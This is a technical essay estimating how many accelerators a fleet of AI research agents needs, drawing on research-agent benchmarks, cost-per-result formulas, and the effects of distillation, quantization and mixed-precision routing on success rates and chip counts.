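*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many evaluations that a program can score. In MLE-bench, for example, agents enter 75 past data-science competitions, and in PostTrainBench they tune small language models within a time limit. Only three systems on the list had their research reviewed by humans.

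Two of those three submitted papers to ordinary peer review, which is a noisy test. The NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees and found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

Coding scores are a fair proxy for how well an agent can improve a fixed metric, but a weak proxy for its other research work. Coding benchmarks and metric improvement both give the agent a clear target and quick feedback. In a coding benchmark, someone has already picked a problem worth solving, and tests determine whether the agent solved it. An agent doing open-ended research has to work out what evidence would answer the question and notice when an approach has failed.

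### Engineering done, both papers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested those abilities with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's own authors to review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs for each question.

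The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU machines. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a harness bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, so the failures came later. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

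A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own harness, ended in much the same way. This agent did use its whole budget, in just over two days, but it spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Developers have released stronger models since. Still, the result casts doubt on estimates of a fleet's output based on coding scores, because these agents were very good at engineering.

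There seems to be no similar test of a small or compressed model. Pilot runs of Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off produced papers too poor to send to the authors, which suggests that a weaker agent would do worse. But if even the strong agent almost never succeeds, the ratio between the two agents' success rates is not meaningful.

### Strong and cheap models on scored tasks

Comparisons between stronger and cheaper models come almost entirely from research tasks with an automatic score. The broadest is *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which has six tasks, including training a language model from scratch, training a coding agent and writing the software that serves a large model. The agent gets a bare starting codebase, no internet access, between 4 and 12 hours, and up to 16 GB300s. Its score on each task is divided by that of established human-built software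 on the same chips, and the overall index is the average of the six ratios.

The table shows each model in its better harness (Opus and GPT ran in only one):

| Agent | Index | Tasks on which it beat the human-built system | API cost | Index in the other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 1.25 | 5 | $425 | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 0.97 | 3 | $85 | not run |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 0.80 | 2 | $328 | not run |
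| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 0.70 | 1 | $4 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 0.66 | 0 | $52 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 0.62 | 0 | $111 | 0.60 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 0.61 | 0 | $14 | 0.22 |

An index of 1.25 doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is a better researcher than a human. The human baseline is mostly standard software run with published recipes, while the agent had hours to tune its system to improve one metric.

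Among the open models, size predicts the index score poorly. Kimi K3 has more than six times as many parameters as MiniMax M3, but the two score nearly the same when each uses its better harness. For MiniMax M3, at least, the choice of harness affects the score more than this difference in size. Each score seems to come from a single run, so small gaps mean little.

The gap between strong and weak agents depends on the task. When agents trained a coding model by reinforcement learning, the best open model scored 83% as high as Opus 5.5. When they wrote serving software, six of the eight open-model agents produced nothing valid, and the other two scored less than a tenth as high as the human-built software.

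The task that comes closest to testing judgement requires the agent to choose which data to train a small model on before a fixed round of reinforcement learning, without seeing the final tests. Opus 5.5 scored 0.319 and the human recipe 0.175. Five of the open-model agents did worse than an equal mix of all the data (0.117), and four of those did worse than skipping training on the data (0.095).

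Other benchmarks show smaller gaps or a different order. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks and scored each agent on the best of three attempts. Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at a mean cost of $89.90 per task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50, and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 at $33. Keeping the best of three favours an unreliable agent, because in real use somebody has to work out which attempt was best.

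*ARE-bench* (2026) takes its tasks from real researchers' sessions. Under its strict criterion, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 66.2% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 56.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39.6%. A run cost $2.17 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $5.69 with Opus 5.5. Including failed runs, each success cost about $3.30 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $10 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 led on Zhou and colleagues' tasks, but here it was less reliable and more expensive than GPT-6.1 Sol.

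These costs are API prices, which include the seller's margin and don't convert directly into chip time.

### The expenditure horizon

A score at a single budget can't show what happens when an operator spends more. In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, proposed a measure to address this, called the **expenditure horizon**. It is the budget, including the chips for experiments, at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. Spending on the agent produces more progress below that budget, and spending on human labour produces more above it.

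METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. It worked in three steps:

1. Estimate the human rate. Two leading contributors reported about 140 hours of work for a combined 9.8% speedup. Together with an AI model's estimates from the code, this gave about 16 hours, or $2,500, per 1%.
2. Run six models from the record of March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, using 32 H100s for experiments.
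3. Time the agents' solutions again, many times over, and find where each agent's curve crosses the human line.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero. Their logs showed progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the timings. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He or she described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

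The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000 of labour, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The ranking of models is more stable. For a fleet estimate, the most useful result is that the two older models scored zero. They had the same chips and budget, but neither found a speedup that held up when timed again.

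### Accelerator-hours per accepted result

The chip time that a fleet needs for each useful result is

$$\text{accelerator-hours per accepted result} = \frac{\text{attempt} + \text{check}}{\text{success rate}}$$

An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and every attempt needs a check to show whether it worked.

Siraj and Barbati (2026) show in *When Is Smaller Greener?* that the average cost per finished task doesn't depend on how many retries the operator allows. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the operator allows at most $K$ attempts, the expected number of attempts is $(1-(1-p)^K)/p$ and the chance of a success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Dividing the first by the second gives $1/p$ expected attempts per finished task. The limit does change how many tasks get finished.

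Suppose a large model takes 10 accelerator-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a small one takes 1 hour and succeeds 10% of the time:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Success rate | 50% | 10% |
| Cost per accepted result, free checks | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost per accepted result, 2-hour checks | 24 hours | 30 hours |

If checks are free, the small model costs half as much as the large one. If each check takes 2 hours, the small model costs more, because it needs ten checks for each success, compared with two for the large model. They cost the same when a check takes 1.25 hours.

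Checks of that size are common in AI research. One run of the NanoGPT record takes 86 seconds on eight H100s, or about 0.19 H100-hours. METR told its agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, or 1.5 H100-hours, and repeated its own timings at least 40 times, or at least 7.6 H100-hours. These figures are for checking a change of about 1% in a very small model.

### Experiments shrink the small model's discount

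The attempt itself uses chip time to run the agent's model and to run its experiments. A smaller model reduces only the first. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. A replacement model that used no chips would therefore have saved 10–30%, and would have had to keep 70–90% of the original success rate to break even. Distilled students probably keep only 40–70% of their teacher's successes on long or unfamiliar tasks, so on work like this they would raise the cost per result. METR says its harness probably ran more experiments than necessary. With a leaner harness, a smaller model would save a larger share of the cost.

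Experiments take an even larger share of the chip time in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. Its six time limits add up to 58 hours of agent work and 262 GB300-hours for experiments. At the baseline of 57.5 busy agents per GB300, running the agent's model for 58 hours would take about one GB300-hour. Subagents or a heavier model could multiply that by ten, and experiments would still use most of the chip time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about a hundredth as much as Opus 5.5 in API fees, but if both used the chips they were given, their total chip time was almost the same.

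Cerebras found the same effect when it compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the faster Codex-Spark, as researchers. Each had six hours on the same H100 to improve the training code of a small language model. The agent proposed a change, trained for five minutes, and kept the change if the result was at least as good as before. GPT-5.4 had 67% of its proposals accepted and Codex-Spark 17%, so an accepted change took about 7.5 minutes of training with GPT-5.4 and 29 minutes with Codex-Spark. Codex-Spark was about 35 seconds faster per call, too little to make up the difference. Rejected proposals used 20 minutes of GPU time with GPT-5.4 and two hours with Codex-Spark.

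Each model was run once, and the acceptance rule counted ties as successes, so a change that did nothing could pass. However, Cerebras sells fast inference, so it had no obvious commercial reason to favour the slower model.

The small model has its full advantage when an agent mostly reads, reasons and writes code, and runs few experiments. How long that advantage lasts depends on the length of the task. Siraj and Barbati assume, like the earlier formula for long agent runs, that every step has the same chance $\rho$ of succeeding. With free checks, a small model $a$ then uses less energy per success on a task of $L$ steps than a large model $b$ only while

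$$L < \frac{\ln(r_b/r_a)}{\ln(\rho_b/\rho_a)}$$

where $r$ is the energy per step, which roughly tracks chip time in their tests.

The tests covered 15 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, running on one consumer graphics card. In one task the agent kept a running total of an order, and in the other it had to make the correct tool call for each customer request. On the order task at 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used about a tenth of the energy per success of the 27-billion one. But at 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used 39 kilojoules per success, while an 8-billion one used 10.4. On the harder tool task, the 27-billion model became the most efficient at about 50 to 60 steps, and only six of the 15 models completed any task of 50 steps.

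Adding a check shortens the range of task lengths over which the small model uses less energy. For the 3-billion and 8-billion models on the order task, the formula gives a crossover of 107 steps. With a check that uses as much energy as 22 steps of the larger model, the crossover falls to about 69. These were simple synthetic tasks with 15 runs per model and one right answer at every step, so the lengths shouldn't be applied to research, but a check would probably shorten the range there too.

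### When another try helps

Seven independent tries at 10% each give a 52% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.9^7 = 0.52$. That matches one try of the large model in the example. If checking a result takes no accelerator time, the seven tries use 7 accelerator-hours and the large model uses 10. If each check takes 2 accelerator-hours, the totals are 21 and 12.

Everything depends on the word "independent". A benchmark reports an average over tasks, and the same average can hide very different chances on each task. Here are three ways for a model to solve 10 of 100 tasks on the first try:

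| Chance of success on each task | Solved after one try each | Solved after seven tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10 | 52 |
| 50% on 20 tasks, none on the other 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 100% on 10 tasks, none on the other 90 | 10 | 10 |

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, the cheap model Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task and $19 per solved task, which implies a success rate of about 20%. GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task and solved about 47%. If hy4's failures were independent from one try to the next, three tries costing about $11 in total would match the success rate of one Astra try costing about $400. If hy4 can't do most of the tasks it failed, retrying won't help much. To find out which is true, testers have to run each task several times and report the results for each one.

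Research agents often repeat their failures. To explain its results, METR proposes that agents can find only certain types of improvement, so a second run finds the same ones again and doubling the budget doesn't double the gain. Cerebras' two models separately found the same main improvement, a change to how the learning rate falls during training. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's test, most of them permutations of the same few settings. In the shadow evaluations, nearly every failure recurred after both the model and the harness were changed.

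An operator can make attempts less alike by giving each one a different starting idea, a fresh context or a different model. Cerebras cleared old results out of the workspace after its agents drifted from their goal, and gave each experiment its own directory. None of the tests here measures how much varying the attempts raises the success rate over many tries.

Retries also do little when checking the results takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers because reviewing took days and required experts on the exact question. This human work uses no accelerators, so an estimate has to list it separately. An AI reviewer would take less human time, and the ones in the study identified many of the right problems. But one of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer rejected everything, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't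 tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected any paper, because they had no good paper to test it on.

When a check is flawed, a larger share of the accepted results is wrong if the model is weaker. Suppose a check passes every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the large model in the example produces 50 correct results and 2.5 wrong ones that pass, so about 5% of what the fleet accepts is wrong. The small model produces 10 correct results and 4.5 wrong ones that pass, so 31% is wrong. Later agents would then build on these wrong results.

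When a model's success rate on a task is zero, retries use more compute without ever producing an accepted result. The serving software that six of the eight open-model agents failed to produce may be such a task for those six, though one run each is too few to prove it. A quantized agent whose errors accumulate over 150 calls can also have a success rate close to zero on long tasks that it would handle if someone split them up.

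An operator can spend less on failed attempts by stopping them early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the first hour of each attempt accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks, while the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solved tasks. A solution in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. The third hour is expensive because every call resends the history, which has grown longer by then. Reusing context on the operator's own servers would reduce this difference, but even then, many short attempts would often be cheaper than a few long ones if the operator had a good automatic check.

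### Cheap search where a program keeps score

A defender of small models can reply that a program can score a lot of AI research by measuring training speed, serving throughput or benchmark accuracy. An operator could run thousands of small-model agents in parallel and use the scores to pick out the few changes that work, so the agents wouldn't need good judgement. Each failed attempt would use little compute.

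*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted them more than ten times as fast as the humans and occasionally found an excellent one. With 2 hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the best agent. In PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing published papers, agents also led early before humans overtook them. The agents in both tests are long out of date, and newer ones in METR's experiment kept improving as spending rose well into the thousands of dollars.

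Cheaper models can also cost less per success. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), agents chose experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science, and a lab service returned the measurements. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 28% of trials at $1.38 per success, and GPT-6 Astra in 72% at $14.63. Since a program scores each trial, an operator could give Luna several attempts and still pay far less than with Astra.

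But a cheap model saves money only if it succeeds often enough. The open model Qwen3.8-27B, about the size of the student that might replace DeepSeek V4 Pro, succeeded in one of 18 trials. Wen and Liu report that the open models cost three to four times Luna's total of $6.91, so that single success cost between $21 and $28, more than a success cost with the strongest model tested. Qwen3.8-27B used a more basic harness than the OpenAI models, which may explain part of its poor result.

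The reply is therefore strongest for research where experiments are short, the score is reliable, and the small model succeeds at least occasionally on each type of problem. METR expects that improvements to post-training and inference will often be cheap to verify. It expects that some pretraining improvements can be measured accurately only with millions of dollars of computing, although small trial runs can serve as a rough substitute. The earlier finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two open models took less than eight H100-equivalents also favours the cheap fleet, at least for testing ideas.

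Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development consists of work like this, and that automating AI research may not require the open-ended skills their agents lacked. A fleet estimate for scored work can use the formula with measured success rates, but the published success rate for open-ended research is zero out of two questions, so it isn't yet possible to convert chips per agent into chips per discovery there.

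## Combining the three techniques in one estimate

Sparse experts, fewer bits and smaller students each save chips, but the savings partly overlap, and an agent that fails more often needs more attempts to do the same work. The simplest way to keep track of this is to make the estimate in a fixed order:

1. Fix the task mix (context lengths, tokens written, waits for tools) and the speed per agent.
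2. Choose a baseline that someone measured on a loaded system with the same kind of chip, at that speed and on a similar task mix.
3. List the savings that the baseline already includes.
4. Apply only the savings that remain.
5. Calculate the memory floor and the throughput count, and take the larger.
6. Correct for the success rate, and add the chips for checks and experiments.

The example here is 1,000 agents on H200s. In the tables below, "measured" means someone timed or scored a real system, "calculated" means the number comes from arithmetic on other numbers, and "assumed" means it is a judgement.

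### The baseline and what it already includes

The baseline is 715 chips, based on NVIDIA's published figure of 1.4 agents per H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That figure is for coding sessions with contexts of about 27,000 tokens, at a stated 30 tokens a second per agent. If the agents actually received only 20 tokens a second, providing 30 would take at least 1,070 chips. There seems to be no second measurement to check the 1.4 against. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* has no H200 result at 66 or 127 tokens a second per user, two of the speeds it quotes.

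Artificial Analysis recorded the sessions from three open models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5), and every system in the test replays the same turns. The test therefore can't measure any extra turns a weaker model might take to finish the same task.

The baseline already includes the savings from sparse experts and compressed contexts, and almost certainly those from storing the experts' weights at 4 bits. At 8 bits the weights would take 1,600 GB, but an eight-chip H200 server has only 1,128 GB. Artificial Analysis also lists 4-bit weights in its H200 setups for the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

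The gain from speculative decoding is less certain. The H200 setups for V4.1 Flash include versions with and without it. When it was on, the small drafting model left four H200s with too little memory for the default context limit of a million tokens, so Artificial Analysis had to lower the limit to 262,144. An estimator therefore can't multiply the baseline by a standard gain from speculative decoding. The remaining savings for step 4 come from a smaller student and better-tuned software.

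### The student's chip count

Scaling the baseline by active parameters gives a first estimate for two dense students, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 9 billion:

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, all busy | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Speed per agent | 30 tokens a second | Assumed |
| Agents per H200, reference model | 1.4 | Measured |
| H200s for the reference model | 715 | Calculated |
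| H200s for the 27-billion student (715 × 27/49) | 394 | Calculated |
| H200s for the 9-billion student (715 × 9/49) | 132 | Calculated |
| Memory floor, reference model | 7 H200s | Calculated |
| Memory floor, either student | 1 H200 | Calculated |

The throughput count is far above the floor for all three models, so it determines the fleet size. The figures of 394 and 132 are the best that the drop in active parameters can achieve by itself. Both are calculated as if a student's contexts used no more resources than the reference model's, but the 27-billion-parameter student needs twice as much context memory per token.

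The estimated saving could be larger based on memory reads than on arithmetic. On an eight-chip H200 server, the ceilings calculated earlier were 18 agents per chip for the reference model and 59 for the 27-billion-parameter student, a ratio of 3.3. Dividing 715 chips by 3.3 gives 217 chips.

All of these numbers are also based on the weakly tuned H200 baseline. With 394 chips for 1,000 agents, each chip would serve 2.5 agents, although its memory could hold nine copies of the student's weights. Other measurements suggest that this is far too few. *QuantClaw* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of quantized agents by Huawei and two universities, reports serving 16 to 40 requests at once on GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, at about 100 tokens a second each. The prompts were at most 8,192 tokens long, and the results table doesn't name the hardware, so these figures don't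 convert directly into agents per H200.

The reference model reached 28% of its calculated ceiling on the GB300 rack, compared with 8% on the H200, which gives some idea of how much good tuning can help. If H200 servers also reached 28%, the reference model would need about 200 chips and the 27-billion-parameter student about 60. These figures depend on an assumed efficiency, whereas the estimates of 715 and 394 are based more closely on measurements, but the lower figures are probably more accurate for a capable operator.

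### Savings that multiply and savings that overlap

The memory savings from using fewer weights and fewer bits per weight multiply exactly, because the memory for the weights is the number of weights times the bits per weight. Going from 1.6 trillion weights at 16 bits to 27 billion at 4.5 bits cuts that memory from 3,200 GB to 15 GB, a factor of 59 from the smaller model times 3.6 from the fewer bits.

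The savings from sparsity and lower precision multiply in the same way when a chip serves a single agent. SemiAnalysis estimates that GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, reads 42 GB per token in 8 bits and 21 GB in 4 bits. A dense model of that size would read 744 GB in 8 bits. At 21 GB per token, an eight-chip B200 server should be able to give one agent 3,047 tokens a second. In tests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the fastest 4-bit result from ordinary serving software was 181 tokens a second, on a GB300 rack. TileRT, a program built for speed at a batch size of one, reached 340 on the B200 server in 8 bits.

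The rest of the time goes mostly on starting and synchronising thousands of small GPU programs, which takes the same time however few bytes they read. Sparse models are prone to this because each expert is a separate small multiplication. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, found that a model with 64 experts per layer took only 1.55 times as long to process 32 times as many tokens. They used research code that starts the experts one by one, and commercial serving software does much better. But the result is a reason to distrust any estimate of chip savings made by multiplying three savings in bytes.

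Quantization saves less after distillation. Once a student's weights are small, an H200 spends most of each pass reading contexts, so cutting the weights further does little. The earlier calculation gives the 27-billion-parameter student a ceiling of 59 agents per H200 at 4 bits, 52 at 8 bits and 37 at 16 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 adds only about 13%. In the GLM-4.7-Flash tests, going from 16 bits to 4 raised throughput by 14% on average, with gains from 6% to 30%.

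The savings from distillation and sparsity also overlap, which is why the dense 27-billion-parameter student cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of only 1.8. A sparse student would save more but lose some quality.

### Small models lose more at 4 bits

Distillation and quantization interact worst in quality. The widest comparison across model sizes is *Exploring the Trade-Offs* by Lee, Park and colleagues, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025. They applied four quantization methods to models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and tested them on 13 datasets. The Llama models had these average scores on six older, mostly multiple-choice tests:

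| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 47.8 | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| 3 billion | 61.5 | 59.6 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 69.2 | 66.9–68.0 | 67.4 |
| 70 billion | 78.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| 405 billion | 81.9 | 81.8 | 82.2 |

On a harder set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 2 of its 23 points when quantized to 4 bits, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 to 1.9 of its 41. A student with 27 billion parameters is between the two in size.

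Even a very large model can lose much of its accuracy in a bad conversion. The 405-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions fell from 76.2 to 47.5 under AWQ, but only to 72.9 under GPTQ. With SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, its score on a test of professional knowledge fell from 60.0 to 18.2. Lee and colleagues also found that AWQ usually beat GPTQ, the opposite of what Kurtić and colleagues found, so an estimator shouldn't assume a fixed loss for either method.

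Zhang and colleagues tested agents rather than single answers. They ran six models on 104 tasks, six times each, at their usual precision and in NVFP4:

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Score, 8 or 16 bits | Score, NVFP4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 0.427 | 0.411 | −4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 | 0.637 | 0.603 | −5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 0.669 | 0.655 | −2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 | 0.676 | 0.682 | +1% |
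| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 0.705 | 0.694 | −2% |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 0.713 | 0.723 | +1% |

Zhang and colleagues fit a smooth curve in which the loss shrinks as models grow. The fit is loose, since the 30-billion-parameter model lost more than the 9-billion one, but the trend agrees with the IJCAI study. The tasks were short, averaging 17 to 72 seconds before quantization.

Over a long task the loss can be worse than these scores suggest, because quantization tends to make a model's existing mistakes more frequent. Suppose the reference model makes a fatal mistake in 0.2% of its calls and the student in 0.5%, and that 4 bits raises both rates by half. Over 150 calls, the reference model would keep 86% of the successes it had before quantization, and the student only 69%. For a small student on H200s, 8 bits may be the better choice, because retries could easily use up the extra 13% of throughput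 from 4 bits.

### Quantized experts

Rounding a sparse model's weights can change which experts the router picks, but recent tests suggest that this causes little further loss of quality. Sakthivel and colleagues quantized OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that uses 8 of 64 experts per layer, and found that 4-bit weights changed 0.53 of the 8 chosen experts per token on average. They then ran the full-precision model but forced it to use the 4-bit version's choices. This reproduced only 2.7% of the quality loss, and the rest came from the rounded weights themselves. The swaps mostly involve the eighth-best and ninth-best experts for a token, which seem to do nearly the same job.

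Keeping the routers at 16 bits reduced changed choices by a fifth but made quality slightly worse. This test covered one small model and one quantization program. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) instead fixed the router's choices in a quantized model and attributed 7–15% of its changed outputs at 4 bits to routing, more than 2.7% but still a minor share. At 8 bits the share was 48–66%, though some of those changes may come from exact ties between experts. An estimate therefore needs only the ordinary allowance for 4-bit weights, with no separate one for routing.

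The losses grow quickly below 4 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, had an average score of 72.7 at 16 bits, 70.9 at 3 bits and 58.7 at 2 bits. Giving some experts more bits than others raised the 2-bit score to 62.6 with the same memory. The tests are short, so they probably understate the loss over a long agent run.

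### Retries and checks

The earlier formula for accelerator-hours per accepted result can compare a student directly with the reference model. Let $s$ be the student's chip count divided by the reference model's, and $k$ the share of the reference model's successes that the student keeps. Let $c$ be the chip time for checks and experiments per attempt, divided by the chip time the reference model needs for one attempt. Then

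$$\frac{\text{student's chip time per accepted result}}{\text{reference model's}} = \frac{s + c}{k\,(1 + c)}$$

If the checks take no compute, $c$ is zero and the student saves chips only if $k$ is larger than $s$, which is 55% for the 27-billion-parameter student.

For the middle case, suppose an attempt takes ten hours of agent time. At 0.715 chips per agent, the reference model uses about 7 H200-hours. A check the size of METR's eight confirmation runs takes 1.5 hours of chip time, so $c$ is about 0.2. In the unfavourable case, checks and experiments use as much chip time as the reference model, which is still less than in most of METR's runs.

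The table shows how many H200s each fleet needs to produce as many accepted results as 1,000 agents on the reference model. The students' chip counts before correction are 394 and 132 in every case:

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s for checks and experiments, per 1,000 agents | 0 | 143 | 715 | Assumed |
| Reference fleet, including checks | 715 | 858 | 1,430 | Calculated |
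| 27-billion student: successes kept after distillation | 85% | 70% | 40% | Assumed |
| 27-billion student: successes kept after going to 4 bits | 100% | 95% | 90% | Assumed |
| **27-billion student: H200s needed** | **464** | **808** | **3,081** | Calculated |
| Change from the reference fleet | −35% | −6% | +115% | Calculated |
| 9-billion student: successes kept in all | 60% | 40% | 20% | Assumed |
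| **9-billion student: H200s needed** | **220** | **688** | **4,235** | Calculated |
| Change from the reference fleet | −69% | −20% | +196% | Calculated |

Before the correction, the 27-billion-parameter student saves 45% of the chips and the 9-billion-parameter student saves 82%. In the middle case, these savings fall to 6% and 20%. In the unfavourable case, both students need more chips than the model they replace, because they run more attempts and every attempt needs its own experiments.

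The weakest figures in the table are the shares of the reference model's successes that each student keeps. The shares for the 27-billion-parameter student come from distilled models at most about four times smaller than their teachers, but this student is 59 times smaller than the reference model. The favourable figure of 60% for the 9-billion student comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 60% as high as GLM-5 on short tasks. Those are scores rather than success rates, and nobody has published a success rate for either student on long research tasks. In the middle case, the 9-billion student would have to keep at least 32% of the reference model's successes to save any chips, and the 27-billion student at least 63%.

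Better software wouldn't restore the saving. It would reduce the number of chips needed to run both models but not the number needed for experiments, so checks and experiments would make up a larger share of the total.

### Mixed fleets

An operator can also run the same model at two precisions, or have a strong model plan and check the work while small models do the routine steps.

QuantClaw is an example of the first. It sorts each request by type, using simple rules and a small classifier that together label about 92% of requests correctly. It then sends the types that suffer from rounding to a high-precision copy and the rest to a 4-bit copy. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two versions of PinchBench, a set of agent tasks:

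| Model and benchmark version | Score, all 8 or 16 bits | Score, all 4 bits | Score, routed | Routed cost vs 8 or 16 bits | Routed cost vs 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, v1.2.0 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 84.1 | −22% | −12% |
| GLM-5, v1.2.0 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.1 | −6% | +13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, v2.0.0 | 77.0 | 73.9 | 77.0 | −2% | −2% |
| GLM-5, v2.0.0 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 85.6 | −21% | −9% |

The scores look good, but the costs don't measure how many chips were needed. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit token costs 85% as much as a high-precision one. If token counts were equal, routing could not save more than 15% or cost less than running everything in 4 bits. It did both in two of the four rows, so the routed runs must have used fewer tokens. That may be a benefit of routing or just variation between runs.

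Chips that serve both the 8-bit and 4-bit copies need memory for both sets of weights. GLM-5's weights would take about six H200s in 8 bits and three more in 4 bits, so a small fleet would need more chips with routing than without it. Rounding hurt performance most on code and command-line tasks, which make up most of an AI research agent's work. It had little effect on tasks labelled "research".

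Handing over in the middle of a task is harder. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, stopped 4-bit agents at the first step where the BF16 version of the same model would have used its tools differently. They then continued the task with all four combinations of which version chose the next action and which version finished the task. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, tested on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks.

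Replacing a single 4-bit action with the BF16 one changed the outcome of 15.5–20.9% of runs. But it caused about as many failures as it fixed, so the average success rate hardly changed. On 34 telecom tasks set aside for a final test, it caused more failures than it fixed. In one airline task, the 4-bit agent looked up a reservation that didn't exist, while the BF16 version looked up the customer's profile. The better action fixed the failure only when the BF16 version also completed the rest of the task.

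Many of these changes in outcome have nothing to do with precision. When Lyu and colleagues swapped in an action from a second 4-bit version of the same model, about as many outcomes changed as with a high-precision action. Reordering the arguments of a tool call, which doesn't change what the call does, also changed some outcomes. So if a few failed tasks succeed after a high-precision step is swapped in, an operator can't conclude that the extra bits helped.

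Having the BF16 model take over the rest of the task worked better when the low-precision version was badly damaged. With the 8-billion-parameter model crudely rounded to 3 bits, using BF16 for one action changed the success rate by −0.4 points, while using it for that action and all later ones raised the rate by 18.4 points (95% interval 9.4 to 28.2). Three of the five low-bit settings showed no clear gain even with the full takeover.

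Choosing when to switch from the 4-bit model to the BF16 version is also hard. Lyu and colleagues tried a rule that switches when the 4-bit model's next-token prediction is uncertain. The rule picked steps that affected the task's outcome more often than random choice did, but its net benefit was no clearer. Among the 1,020 steps they tested, a BF16 action would have fixed 38 failed tasks and made 31 successful ones fail. Even a perfect rule could therefore have raised the success rate by only about 4 percentage points.

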